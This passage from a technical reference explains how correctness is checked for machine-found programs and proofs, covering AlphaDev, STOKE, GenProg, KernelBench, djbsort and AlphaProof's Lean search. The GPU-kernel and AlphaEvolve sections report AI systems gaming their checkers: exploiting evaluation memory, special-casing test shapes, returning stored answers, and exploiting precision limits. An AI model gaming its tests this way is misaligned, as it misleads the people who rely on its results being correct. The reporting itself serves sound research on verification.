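The number of orderings grows so fast that six elements already slowed AlphaDev's training considerably. Sorting networks can be checked with fewer tests because a network that sorts every input of zeros and ones sorts every input, a well-known result called the zero-one principle. For example, a network that wrongly returns 9 ahead of 4 also fails the test made by replacing every input element that is 9 or more with 1 and every other element with 0. Each comparator still puts the smaller value first, so the network returns 1 ahead of 0. Eight elements therefore need 256 tests, instead of the 545,835 needed to cover all the orderings with ties.

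AlphaDev's programs use separate instructions for a comparison and the conditional moves that follow it, rather than whole comparators, and a move may copy values that weren't compared. Replacing numbers with zeros and ones can turn "less" into "equal", and then different moves happen.

Mankowitz and colleagues give a 26-instruction program for four elements that sorts all 16 inputs of zeros and ones but fails on 4, 3, 2, 1. Following the instructions by hand gives 2, 2, 3, 4, which loses the 1 and duplicates the 2. The program is two instructions shorter than AlphaDev's correct routine, so if the game had tested only zeros and ones while rewarding short programs, this incorrect program would have earned a higher reward than the correct one.

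They then proved that the shortcut is valid again under an extra condition. Whenever a comparison finds two equal values on an input of zeros and ones, every conditional move that depends on it must have that same value in both its source and its destination, so that it makes no difference whether the move happens. The 26-instruction program violates this condition on the input 1, 1, 1, 0, where one comparison finds two 1s and the next instruction copies a 0 over one of them.

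The condition can be checked on the same inputs of zeros and ones, so it needs no extra tests. It may rule out some correct programs, perhaps including shorter ones, but it let AlphaDev go from sorting six elements to sorting eight with a similar amount of computation.

Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp also found that testing only zeros and ones is not always enough. They had proved that it is enough when a solver decides whether to reuse the register from AlphaDev's pattern. When they let the solver consider other registers too, it often found no counterexample among zeros and ones. Every time they then had to check with whole numbers, they found a counterexample, so removing the instruction would have been wrong.

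### Why ties matter

The tests also need to include ties, because a program can behave differently when two elements are equal. Ullrich and Hack (2025), in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, searched for short sorting programs without a neural network and tested candidates for n elements only on the n! arrangements of the numbers 1 to n. They state that a program that sorts all of these correctly is correct for every input, because their programs contain no constants and so can't distinguish one set of numbers from another. That reasoning holds for sets of distinct numbers, but it doesn't cover inputs with ties.

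The following counterexample is this reference's own, checked by hand. It uses only instructions that Ullrich and Hack allow. Start with any correct program that sorts three elements into registers r1, r2 and r3, then add four instructions:

1. Copy r3 into a spare register.
2. Compare r1 with r2.
3. Copy r1 into r3.
4. If r1 was less than r2, copy the spare register back into r3.

On each of the six inputs without ties, the registers hold 1, 2, 3 after the sort. Since 1 is less than 2, the last instruction restores r3, and the program passes. With the input 1, 1, 2, r1 and r2 compare equal, so the last instruction does nothing and the program returns 1, 1, 1.

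These four instructions show that passing every test without ties doesn't prove that a program sorts correctly, although nobody would write them on purpose and a search for the shortest program would normally drop them. For three elements, adding seven tests for the orderings with ties would complete the proof.

Ullrich and Hack's search keeps track of what a partial program has done to all n! arrangements at once. It extends the most promising partial programs by one instruction at a time and uses several ways of discarding the rest:

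- If a number has disappeared from every register in any of the runs, no later instruction can bring it back, so the search drops the program.
- If two partial programs leave the same contents in every run, the search keeps only one.
- The search works out in advance how many instructions each single arrangement needs. If one of them can't be finished within the remaining budget, neither can the whole program.

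An optional fourth rule drops programs that have made much less progress than the best one of about the same length. It makes the search much faster but can discard shortest solutions. With this rule, an ordinary computer found programs for three, four and five elements in about 0.1 seconds, 2.4 seconds and 11 minutes. AlphaDev took about 6 minutes, 30 minutes and 17.5 hours on Google's specialized chips.

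The shortest programs have 11 instructions for three elements and 20 for four. Ullrich and Hack's counts exclude loads and stores, which add six and eight instructions, so these lengths match AlphaDev's 17 and 28. They found 5,602 programs of 11 instructions for three elements. They tested only inputs whose elements were all different, so some of these programs could fail when two elements are equal.

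Their most important result, that no 19-instruction program sorts four elements, holds even though leaving out inputs with ties can let a wrong program through. A two-week search without the risky rule found no 19-instruction program that passes the 24 tests without ties. A correct program would have to pass those 24 as part of the full set of 75, so none exists at that length.

The result depends on the instructions they allowed. Conditional moves could act on "less" or "greater", but not on "less or equal" or "greater or equal", which AlphaDev also uses. The size they give for the search space also implies only one spare register, so the proof doesn't necessarily cover every program that AlphaDev could have written.

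### Verifying arrays of a thousand elements

Testing every ordering, or even every input of zeros and ones, is infeasible for an array of 1,024 elements. A verifier can handle much larger arrays than exhaustive testing can if it uses the program's structure. Daniel J. Bernstein's sorting library, djbsort (2026), includes tools that do this for the library's routines.

The tools start from the compiled machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. The first works out every operation the code performs for an array of a given length. The second rewrites those operations as a sequence of "min" and "max". The zero-one principle then applies, because it holds for programs made only of these two operations, even if they aren't arranged in whole comparators. The 26-instruction program that passed the zero-one tests without sorting correctly would fail this step, because it can't be rewritten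 using only min and max.

The third tool uses the fact that djbsort sorts by merging, or combining two sorted lists into one. It divides the program into merges and tests each one separately. This takes very few tests, because the lists going into a merge are already sorted. For example, four tests are enough to check a merge of a list of three with a list of five. In each test, the longer list gets five consecutive numbers from 0 to 7, starting at 0, 1, 2 or 3, and the shorter list gets the other three. If the longer list starts at 2, the shorter list is 0, 1, 7.

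A small mistake in choosing such a set would undermine the proof. According to the djbsort documentation, a 1987 paper proposed this kind of short test list for merging, but its published list was too small by one. A correct list appeared in 2007.

On a large server, the tools checked four versions of the sorting code at every length from 0 to 1,024 in 71 minutes. All 4,100 checks succeeded.

These proofs rely on the rules that turn machine instructions into min and max. Each run tests the rules it uses on a random input. This could miss a rule that is wrong only in rare cases, so a separate script uses a solver to check the rules on all inputs of various sizes. The tools can also reject correct code if they don't recognize the instructions. For example, correct code for 32-bit ARM processors, which compare 64-bit numbers in two halves, failed verification until somebody added new rules.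 The tools also can't handle sorting programs that aren't built from merges.

### VarInt and its 80 inputs

AlphaDev also worked on a routine that decodes VarInt, for which testing by order makes no sense. Google's Protocol Buffers use the VarInt format to store small numbers in fewer bytes. Each byte holds one bit that shows whether another byte follows and seven bits of the number, with the lowest seven in the first byte. The number 300, for instance, becomes 10101100 00000010. To recover it, a program drops the first bit of each byte, reverses the order of the two groups, and joins them.

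AlphaDev found a 27-instruction decoder, four instructions shorter than the human version and about three times as fast on single values. Mankowitz and colleagues rewarded AlphaDev for decoding 80 inputs chosen to cover common uses. The decoder does arithmetic on the bits themselves, so no argument about order extends those 80 results to other numbers. A decoder that failed only on certain five-byte numbers could get full reward if none of them were among the 80.

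The decoder may well be correct, and testing it on every possible input looks feasible. If the numbers have 32 bits, there are about 4.3 billion of them, and an ordinary computer could probably test a routine this short on all of them within minutes. That would be too slow to repeat for every candidate during the search, but only the winner would need the test. In another experiment, on a small competitive programming problem, Mankowitz and colleagues did check AlphaDev's programs on every possible input.

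## Test suites and speed measurements: what no proof covers

AlphaDev's VarInt decoder earned its full reward on 80 inputs, and no argument shows that it is correct on the rest. Most automated searches for programs also use a sample of tests to judge correctness, because their programs are too long for an equivalence checker and have too many possible inputs to test them all. Even STOKE and AlphaDev only estimate or measure speed, without proving it.

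### GenProg's patches

GenProg searches for repairs by randomly editing a faulty program, deleting statements or copying them in from elsewhere in the same program. It once "repaired" a sorting program by making it return an empty list. In 2012 its developers reported that it had repaired 55 of 105 bugs in real C programs.

Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined those patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. For 37 of the 55 bugs, the patched programs gave wrong outputs even on the tests they had supposedly passed, because the scripts that ran the tests were faulty. Patches for the other 18 bugs did pass, but only two bugs had a correct patch. Most of the passing patches removed functionality. If a feature crashes the program on one test and no other test uses it, deleting the feature is enough to pass every test.

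Qi and colleagues also wrote Kali, a repair program that can only remove functionality. It found correct patches for at least as many bugs as GenProg had. GenProg's wider search had therefore gained very little, and better tests would have helped more than a better search. GenProg's search was also weak by today's standards. It chose edits more or less blindly, without any information about the tests, and dozens of its wrong patches still passed them.

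### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to write programs for graphics processors (GPUs) and improve them over many rounds. Programmers call such programs kernels, a term unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant. Sakana claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch, a standard software library for neural networks.

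Outside programmers tried to confirm Sakana AI's speedups but could not. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes Sakana's later statement that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code", which let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1* describes a similar fault. The benchmark has 250 GPU programming tasks, each with a trusted reference program in PyTorch. If the checker reads a candidate's answer from memory that still holds the reference program's answer, a candidate that does nothing will pass. Adding more test inputs wouldn't help, because the correct answer would already be in memory each time.

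Lange, Sun and colleagues at Sakana later tried to measure how much loopholes inflate measured speedups. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), they ran their system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 times when they removed the tasks with known loopholes. Some of the programs that exploited loopholes had apparent speedups of 50 to 120 times, so even a few would raise the average.

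Their repaired benchmark tests each program with several input settings and several sets of starting values, so that a program written for one setting fails on the others. Language models screen candidates before these tests, which saves computation. The screening is far from sound, since the best screen was right 82% of the time on a small set of examples.

### How many accepted programs are wrong

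Ye and colleagues' figure of 39.5% comes from the largest of the later audits, *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Shah and Shrestha, 2026). Shah and Shrestha tested 2,638 GPU programs from a public collection, all of which had been accepted by the pipeline that produced them. They checked whether each program still worked on arrays of other shapes, gave the same output on every run, and handled special values properly. Of the programs tested, 62.1% had at least one violation, and 39.5% had one that no allowance for rounding could excuse.

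Most of the programs in that 39.5% mishandle "not a number" and infinity, the special values that a floating-point program produces when a calculation breaks down. The reference passed these values on, while the faulty programs replaced them with ordinary numbers. This might not matter to someone who never meets such values, but it might matter a great deal to someone training a large neural network, where they are often the first sign that the training has gone wrong. Without this fault, the 39.5% falls to 8.7%. So the share of wrong programs in the same collection could be anything from 8.7% to 62.1%, depending on the specification.

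These figures don't separate cheating from ordinary mistakes, and many of the faults look like mistakes, such as code that works for one array shape because its author considered only that shape. When Shah and Shrestha also counted programs that rejected arrays of another shape, the 39.5% rose to 41.1%.

Li, Song and colleagues (2026) report worse numbers in *KernelAudit*. They examined six existing checkers on 716 programs. Of the programs that the checkers accepted and the researchers could judge, between 51.7% and 66.9% failed the audit. These numbers are easy to misread because some of the 716 programs were deliberately faulty, and the failures include some that returned correct answers but called a forbidden library routine or distorted their own timing.

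Their more useful result is that stricter checking leaves more tasks without a program. They had each checker try to pick a program for each of 232 tasks. The six existing checkers picked one for between 40.1% and 90.5% of the tasks, and between 15.1% and 40.5% of their picks were unsafe. The stricter audit accepted programs for only 62 tasks, or 26.7%, and at most two of those programs were unsafe. It therefore suits a search that can keep generating candidates better than it suits someone who needs an answer for every task today.

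### A program that returned its input

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) contains the best example of a program tailored to its tests. One KernelBench task asks for ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. The standard test inputs all lay between 0 and 1. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a program that returned its input unchanged whenever the array had the shape used in the tests, and the measured speedup was 374 times.

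This program ran correct code on arrays of any other shape, so testing more shapes, as Shah and Shrestha did, would have missed it. Zhang and colleagues kept the shapes but made the numbers larger, smaller or negative. Their hidden tests affected about 14% of the benchmark's problems.

The models could usually do the tasks honestly. Given five attempts at each problem, GPT-5.5 wrote a program that was correct under the hidden tests for 98.4% of the problems. But the benchmark reports the fastest program that passes, and skipping the work usually makes a program faster.

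After the corrections, 453 programs were still faster than PyTorch. Zhang and colleagues had two language models check all of them for cheating, then read the six programs that both had flagged. Four of the six did cheat, which is under 1% of the 453, but this count leaves out any trick that either model missed.

### Tolerances

GPU programs mostly work with floating-point numbers, so their answers rarely match a reference exactly. KernelBench accepts an output y′ if

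|y′ − y| ≤ t + t|y|,

where y is the reference's answer and t is 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers and 0.01 for 16-bit ones. If all the right answers are smaller than t, a program that returns only zeros will pass. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) reports two programs that got through this way without doing the work. Nobody had trained the model against the checker or rewarded it for speed. The programs simply turned up among its answers.

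AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models evolve programs against an automatic score, had similar trouble in mathematics. Tao (2025), in the blog post *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, describes asking it for a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at equal distances. The checker counted distances as equal if they agreed to high precision. AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same place, so the differences between their distances were too small for the checker to detect.

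Tao's remedy is exact arithmetic, or interval arithmetic, which keeps guaranteed upper and lower bounds on each number so that the checker can score the worst case. This works well for a polygon, which is a single finished object to check, but is much harder for a GPU program, which has to give acceptable answers on inputs nobody has seen.

A tighter tolerance can catch more bugs, but it can also reject correct programs. Shah and Shrestha cite an experiment in which tolerances fitted to each operation raised the share of planted bugs that testing caught from 73.2% to 82.4%. The fitted tolerances also rejected 20 of 1,882 correct programs, while the looser ones rejected none.

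### Do the repairs hold?

Better tests catch more bugs. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) describes random tests over many shapes and values that caught all nine faulty programs in a set of 24 and passed all 15 correct ones. However, the experimenters had planted the faults themselves. A search that gets its reward from those same tests would keep any bugs they miss.

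As Stanford Scaling Intelligence patched known exploits in KernelBench, new ones appeared that were often harder to detect. The group advises people to read any program with a very high score.

Telling the model not to cheat works poorly. Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents*, added such an instruction to GPT-5-mini's prompts in four setups. The number of attempts they flagged as gaming fell in two setups and rose in the other two, in one case from 50 to 95. They also found that once an agent found a shortcut, its later attempts tended to inherit it. Including the gaming and the bare library calls in the results would have raised one agent's average speedup from 2.85 to 5.34 times.

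### Strong checks or mild searches

Comparing these results with STOKE's and AlphaDev's does not show that proof made the difference, because the systems differ in other ways too. STOKE and AlphaDev wrote short programs from a limited set of instructions and could not read or change the code that checked them. A language model writes whole files, has seen a great deal of test code, and may run its program alongside the checker. Perhaps STOKE and AlphaDev would have produced few wrong programs even under weak checks. Massalin's superoptimizer relied on tests, and Massalin had not found a wrong program among those that passed.

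A fairer comparison uses the same search with a weaker check. For example, if AlphaDev had tested programs only on inputs made up of zeros and ones, its incorrect 26-instruction program would have received a higher reward than its correct one.

Kowalewski's bachelor's thesis, *Evaluating STOKE* (2022), provides another, apparently without intending to. Kowalewski reran several of STOKE's original experiments, including one on a function that takes x, a, b and c and moves x one step around a cycle in which a becomes b, b becomes c and c becomes a. The function returns b if x = a, a if x = c, and c otherwise. Schkufza and colleagues had published a correct version with five instructions. Kowalewski's run produced a version with four, which Kowalewski praises for halving the running time.

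Those four instructions return c whatever x is, as you can check by hand. They are wrong whenever x equals a or c, unless two of the other values are equal. STOKE normally draws its test inputs at random, and two random 32-bit numbers are equal about once in 4.3 billion tries, so a program that always returns c would almost certainly pass all 32 tests. An equivalence checker would reject it, because a solver can find the case x = a directly.

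In another of Kowalewski's experiments, on the travelling salesman problem, STOKE's rewrites passed every generated test and then crashed when the full program used them. Two cases from one thesis are too few to give a rate, and the four instructions could be a misprint. Still, the cases are what one would expect if STOKE's results had been correct because of the proof, and not because random search seldom finds wrong programs that pass the tests. Schkufza and colleagues didn't report how many of STOKE's candidates passed the tests and failed the proof, which would settle the question.

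Researchers can also keep the checks the same and change the search. Hari and colleagues flagged 104 to 139 attempts in each GPT-5.2 setup for returning a stored or constant answer. Weaker models rarely did this.

When the check is unsound, the result depends heavily on the searcher. But even a low rate of cheating is a problem if a search makes many attempts and keeps the best. If an agent cheated 1% of the time, 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of including at least one cheat, and that cheat might well have the top score. GenProg and the programs that returned zeros also show that wrong answers can pass weak tests without deliberate cheating. A sound verifier would reject a wrong program from any of these searches.

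### Predicting speed

Speed needs to be treated separately from correctness because a slow program is a much smaller problem than a wrong one. If a sorting routine is correct but slower than its makers hoped, it still sorts lists, and people can time it and switch back to the old one. A routine that loses one number in a rare case may corrupt data for years before anybody notices.

STOKE predicts a program's running time by adding up the typical delays of its instructions. Schkufza and colleagues plotted this sum against measured times for their benchmarks and for other rewrites they had generated. They found that the two correlated well, with some clear outliers, but gave no coefficient. The outliers were programs in which the processor could execute unusually many or few instructions at once. For example, three multiplications with a delay of three cycles each always add up to 9 cycles.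 That is about right if each multiplication needs the previous result, but a modern processor can overlap independent multiplications and finish all three in about 5.

The timing at the end of a run covers only rewrites whose cost is within 20% of the lowest. This corrects small errors in the ranking, but a fast program that was predicted to be much slower than it is never gets timed.

Measured gains don't always carry over to another machine. Kowalewski's rerun included a function that counts the 1s in a binary number, which STOKE reduced from 49 instructions to one. This saved 10% to 14% of the running time compared with gcc's optimized code, but Kowalewski puts the original claim at more than 50%. For another function, which multiplies and adds short arrays, the gain disappeared. The largest speedup in the rerun, 51%, came from the program that always returned c.

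### Length as a proxy

When AlphaDev's reward penalizes each added instruction, it uses program length as a proxy for running time. Mankowitz and colleagues tested this proxy with a random-search version of AlphaDev. They generated correct sorting programs of different lengths, timed them, and calculated the correlation between length and time. The correlation is 1 if time rises in a straight line with length, 0 if there is no linear relation, and −1 if time falls in a straight line as length increases.

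The correlation was 1.00 for programs that sort exactly three or four elements, and at least 0.98 for those that sort exactly five, six or seven. These programs have no jumps, so the processor runs every instruction every time.

Program length failed as a proxy for running time in variable sorts, which accept any number of elements up to a maximum. These programs contain jumps, so a long one may skip most of its instructions on a given input. The correlation between length and running time was 0.65 for variable sort 3, −0.02 for variable sort 4 and −0.68 for variable sort 5. A search for short programs would therefore have tended to find slow ones for variable sort 5. Mankowitz and colleagues instead based AlphaDev's reward on measured running time for these tasks. They did the same for a competitive programming problem, where AlphaDev found a 29-instruction program that ran faster than a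 13-instruction human one by replacing slow multiplications with additions and subtractions.

Even a correlation of 1.00 describes only the programs in the sample. Neri wrote the standard three-element sorting network in plain C++, which recent compilers turn into 18 instructions, compared with 17 in AlphaDev's routine. In six comparisons with different compilers and processors, Neri's version was still between 1.06 and 1.29 times as fast. The search rewarded correctness and short length, and AlphaDev's routine did well on both.

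### Faster than what?

Measuring speed directly avoids a bad proxy, but somebody still has to choose what to compare against. In KernelBench's standard comparison, GPT-5.5's programs were on average 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch. Zhang and colleagues got 0.88, meaning the programs were slower than PyTorch. Most of the drop came from a setting that the standard comparison had left off, not from wrong answers. NVIDIA's chips have a mode that multiplies matrices much faster at slightly lower precision, and PyTorch users can turn it on with one line of code. On the benchmark's middle level, turning it on cut GPT-5.5's speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests then lowered it only to 0.85.

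The choice of baseline can also make PyTorch look worse than one might expect. When Zhang and colleagues used 16-bit numbers, for which PyTorch uses the fast hardware by default, GPT-5.5's programs on that level were 1.63 times as fast as PyTorch.

Timings of very short tasks are unreliable too. The original ReLU task took 0.013 milliseconds, so starting the GPU program could take much longer than the computation itself. Stanford Scaling Intelligence enlarged the task until it took about 7 milliseconds.

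One useful check on a speed measurement is to compare it with the chip's maximum speed. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices the standard way takes about 2 × 4,096³, or 137 billion, operations. NVIDIA's H100 chip can do at most about 990 trillion of these a second in a common 16-bit format, so the multiplication takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. If a program finishes sooner, something is wrong, unless it uses a method that needs fewer operations. Hari and colleagues applied a limit of this sort and found that it caught few cheating programs, because most of them still took longer than the minimum time.

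### Sorting in libc++

AlphaDev's sorting routines had a more practical test because they were added to libc++, the LLVM project's C++ standard library. Mankowitz and colleagues timed the library's sort function before and after the change on three processors. The table shows some of their results, where a negative number means the new version took less time.

| Elements | 32-bit integers, Intel Skylake | Floating-point, Intel Skylake | Floating-point, ARMv8 | Floating-point, AMD Zen 2 |
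|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −55.2% | −60.7% | −54.9% | −67.1% |
| 5 | −70.9% | −71.1% | −59.2% | −78.6% |
| 16 | −9.1% | +2.1% | −3.8% | −9.7% |
| 256 | −4.1% | +0.4% | −2.9% | −2.6% |
| 1,024 | −2.8% | +0.5% | −2.6% | −2.0% |
| 262,144 | −1.0% | +1.2% | −1.6% | −0.8% |

The speed gains are large for arrays of three to five elements and mostly between 1% and 3% for long arrays, where the short routines do only a small part of the sorting. On the Intel processor, sorting became slightly slower for floating-point arrays of 16 elements and of 256 or more.

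The large gains on tiny arrays also come less from AlphaDev's shorter code than they appear to. AlphaDev's four-element routine has exactly as many instructions as the standard network, yet the time to sort four elements fell by 57% to 75%. Most of this probably came from replacing the library's old code, which was full of jumps, with jump-free code, which an ordinary sorting network would also have provided.

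The library changed again in August 2024, when *Simplify the implementation of std::sort a bit* (Klauser, 2024) tidied up these routines without making any claim about speed. The developers later removed the patch because it seemed to slow down small inputs. In October, Klauser (2024) restored it with *Reapply*, explaining that it also fixed an earlier slowdown on larger inputs and was worth having overall. Neither patch includes timings. The code still uses the same shortcut as AlphaDev's swap move, and a comment states the assumption that two of the three elements are already in order. Whether the change was an improvement depends on how long people's lists are, which the sorting contract doesn't specify.

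## Proof kernels: AlphaProof and search over Lean proofs

A long, clumsy proof settles a mathematical question as firmly as an elegant one, whereas a slow sorting routine may be useless even if it is correct. A proof search can therefore rely almost entirely on its verifier to evaluate candidates. In Lean, the verifier is the kernel, which can check proofs about infinitely many numbers as well as proofs about finitely many.

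### Statements as types

Programming languages use types to catch mistakes, such as giving a list to a function that expects a whole number. Lean applies the same idea to mathematics. Each statement in Lean is a type, and a proof of the statement is a term (a piece of data) of that type, as Hubert, Mehta and colleagues explain in their AlphaProof paper, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025). The kernel checks a proof by checking that the term has the right type.

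This two-line example, adapted from theirs, proves that "P and Q" implies "Q and P":

```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) : P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P :=
  fun ⟨hp, hq⟩ => ⟨hq, hp⟩
```

The first line is the statement, in which ∧ means "and". A proof of P ∧ Q is a pair containing a proof of P and a proof of Q. A proof of an implication is a function that turns any proof of the left side into a proof of the right side. The second line is such a function. It takes a pair, names the parts hp and hq, and returns them in the opposite order. Since hq proves Q and hp proves P, the new pair has type Q ∧ P, as the statement requires. If the second line returned ⟨hp, hq⟩ instead, the pair would have type P ∧ Q, and the kernel would reject the proof.

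Proof terms for serious theorems are too long to write by hand, so people mostly use tactics, which are small programs that build the term. In the example, the tactics "intro h; simp [h]" could replace the second line. The first assumes P ∧ Q and names the assumption h, and the second simplifies the goal using h. A tactic may work in any way, including by calling a neural network. If it makes a mistake, the finished term will have the wrong type and the kernel will reject it.

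### What acceptance guarantees

When the kernel accepts a proof, the statement follows from the definitions and axioms that the proof uses. An axiom is a statement that Lean takes as given. Three of them are standard in Lean mathematics:

- Two statements are equal if each implies the other.
- From any collection known to be non-empty, a proof may pick an element.
- A proof may treat related objects as equal, as when 1/2 and 2/4 count as the same fraction.

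People usually write long proofs in outline first and fill in the steps later. Lean has a placeholder for this called "sorry", which closes any goal immediately. It uses an extra axiom, sorryAx, and Lean's documentation warns that this axiom can prove anything.

An unfinished step can be easy to miss. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the editor puts its usual check marks next to a theorem even if an earlier theorem it relies on contains a "sorry". The command "#print axioms" finds such gaps by listing every axiom the proof uses, directly or through other theorems. If sorryAx is on the list, the proof or a theorem it relies on is unfinished. If the list includes an axiom the author added, the theorem is only as reliable as that axiom.

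Lean's list of axioms doesn't include assumptions made in the theorem's statement. In an online discussion, Pechersky and Rute (2022) considered two proofs that 3 = 4. One relied on a lemma that 1 = 2, "proved" with "sorry", and Lean listed the "sorry". The other made 1 = 2 a hypothesis of the theorem, and Lean listed no axioms. The second theorem is true, because it claims only that if 1 = 2, then 3 = 4, but someone who read only the list of axioms could think 3 = 4 had been proved.

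The guarantee also depends on the kernel having no bugs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes several additional kernels that can recheck a proof.

### AlphaProof's search

AlphaProof, like AlphaDev, comes from Google DeepMind and treats its task as a single-player game. A position consists of the goals left to prove and the assumptions available for each. A move is a tactic, written as text. Lean runs the tactic and returns either an error or a new position, and AlphaProof wins when no goals remain. AlphaProof loses one point for each tactic, so shorter proofs score better. AlphaDev penalizes extra instructions in the same way, but for AlphaProof it matters little if length is a poor proxy for quality, because any complete proof is enough.

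Unlike STOKE's equivalence checker, Lean is fast enough to check every tactic, but the check doesn't show whether a legal tactic brings the proof closer to completion. AlphaProof therefore uses a neural network with 3 billion parameters to suggest tactics from the current proof state and estimate how many more the proof will need.

A tree search uses these suggestions and estimates. In position s, it picks the tactic a with the highest value of

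Q(s, a) + c(s) · π(a|s)^(1/τ) · √(Σ N(s, b)) / (N(s, a) + 1).

The first term, γ^(k − 1), favours tactics that seem to bring the proof near its end. Here k is the estimated number of tactics still needed and γ is a discount factor. If γ were 0.9, a proof one step from the end would score 1 and a proof 20 steps from the end would score about 0.14. The second term favours tactics to which the network gives a high probability π but which the search has rarely tried. N(s, a) counts the earlier visits to a tactic, the sum runs over all the tactics tried in that position, and c(s) and τ adjust how widely the search explores.

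Some tactics split a goal into several subgoals, all of which must be proved. The search gives priority to the subgoal that looks hardest, since proofs of the easy ones don't help if the hard one can't be proved. The score of a split goal depends only on its longest branch. Subgoals that need 3 and 10 tactics count as 10, while subgoals that need 6 and 7 count as 7, so training steers the network toward even splits.

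During the search, AlphaProof uses two axioms that should not be accepted in a finished proof. One works like Lean's "sorry" and closes the other subgoals while the search works on one of them. The other replaces a goal with its negation so that AlphaProof can try to disprove it. Taken literally, this second axiom would make a statement true if it leads to a contradiction, when such a statement is actually false. The axioms don't compromise the final results because Hubert and colleagues recheck each one by running standard Lean on the complete file and confirming that the proof uses only the three standard axioms.

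### Eighty million practice problems

AlphaZero could learn chess by playing itself repeatedly from the same opening position, but a theorem prover needs many different statements to prove, and people had written far too few of them in Lean. AlphaProof's network first trained on about 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text) of code and mathematics, then on about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib, the Lean community's library of mathematics. For the main training, Hubert and colleagues used a version of Google's Gemini model to translate about 1 million problems written in ordinary language into Lean. The model translated each problem in many ways, producing about 80 million formal statements.

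A scheduler assigned AlphaProof a statement and chose at random whether the system should try to prove or disprove it. The network learned from the tactics in successful proofs and disproofs, and Hubert and colleagues discarded the failed attempts. The scheduler gave more compute to statements that AlphaProof solved only some of the time than to those it always proved or never solved. It allowed more search after each failure and dropped statements once AlphaProof had disproved them. Training took about 80,000 TPU-days (one TPU-day is a day of work by one of Google's TPU chips), spread over thousands of chips, and the translation took about 100,000 TPU-days.

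Many of the translations were wrong. Even the final translator got only 60% of a set of 50 Olympiad problems right on its first try. These errors do little harm in training because a proof of a mistranslated statement is still a valid proof of something. Suppose a problem asks for a proof that every prime number above 2 is odd, and the translator leaves out "above 2". The new statement is false, and AlphaProof can disprove it by using the number 2 as a counterexample. The disproof is valid, so the network can learn from it. Another mistranslation might contain contradictory assumptions, such as n > 5 and n < 3, from which anything follows. AlphaProof would prove it easily every time, and the scheduler would soon give it a low priority.

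Flawed specifications did more damage in Tan's experiment with Dafny programs than in AlphaProof's training, because some of the tasks used to measure Tan's progress were also flawed. Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on statements that people had formalized, and corrected some of them, including ones that were false or had contradictory assumptions. Proving flawed statements in training used up computing time but could not raise AlphaProof's score on those tests.

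AlphaProof also helped improve the translator. For some problems, experts had already written a correct Lean version. The translator produced its own version, and a fast form of AlphaProof tried to prove that the two were equivalent. When it succeeded, the translation became a training example. This method works only for problems that already have a correct Lean version.

### Training on one hard problem

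If an ordinary search fails, AlphaProof can keep training on the problem itself. Gemini generates hundreds of thousands of variants, such as special cases, generalizations and lemmas that might help. For a claim about all whole numbers, a variant might cover only the even ones. A copy of AlphaProof then trains on these variants and the original together. The variants don't have to be true or equivalent to the original, for the same reason that mistranslations do little harm. Only a proof of the original statement counts as a solution.

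The table shows the share of problems solved on three benchmarks. The miniF2F problems come from school competitions, formal-imo consists of 258 past non-geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and the PutnamBench problems come from an American competition for undergraduates.

| Average computing per problem | miniF2F | formal-imo | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes of search | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
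| 12 TPU-hours of search | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days, with training on variants | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days, with training on variants | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The setting in the last row used 360,000 times as much compute as the one in the first, and raised the formal-imo score from a third to just under 60%. AlphaProof solved over 70% of the algebra and number theory problems in that set but only 20.3% of the combinatorics problems.

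### The 2024 Olympiad

DeepMind froze AlphaProof's main training before the organizers released the 2024 IMO problems. Experts then formalized the five problems that weren't geometry, though their first attempts at one of the combinatorics problems failed for a whole day. AlphaProof solved three of the five, each after two to three days of training on variants, which is far longer than contestants get. The three included the hardest problem of the year, which only five contestants solved. AlphaProof did not solve the two combinatorics problems.

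A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, which brought the total to 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers judged the solutions by the official rules and gave each one full marks.

Some of the problems required an answer as well as a proof, for instance "find all functions with this property". Gemini proposed 500 possible answers to each, and AlphaProof tried to refute them. It spent at most ten minutes on each candidate and disproved 99% of the wrong answers to one problem and 98% to another, but only 7% to the hardest. Gemini's guesses didn't need to be reliable, because the team needed a proof of whichever answer it submitted.

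In 2024, solving problems that strong teenagers can solve was a good result for a formal prover, but by 2026 such systems were working on unsolved problems.

### AlphaProof Nexus

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a successor to AlphaProof that works on open problems. It searches in Lean throughout, starting from a file that contains the target theorem with "sorry" in place of the proof. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, edits the file, Lean returns any error messages, and the model tries again. If a "sorry" remains at the end of a session, the model leaves a comment about what it has learned and starts another session. The full version can also ask AlphaProof to prove or disprove individual steps.

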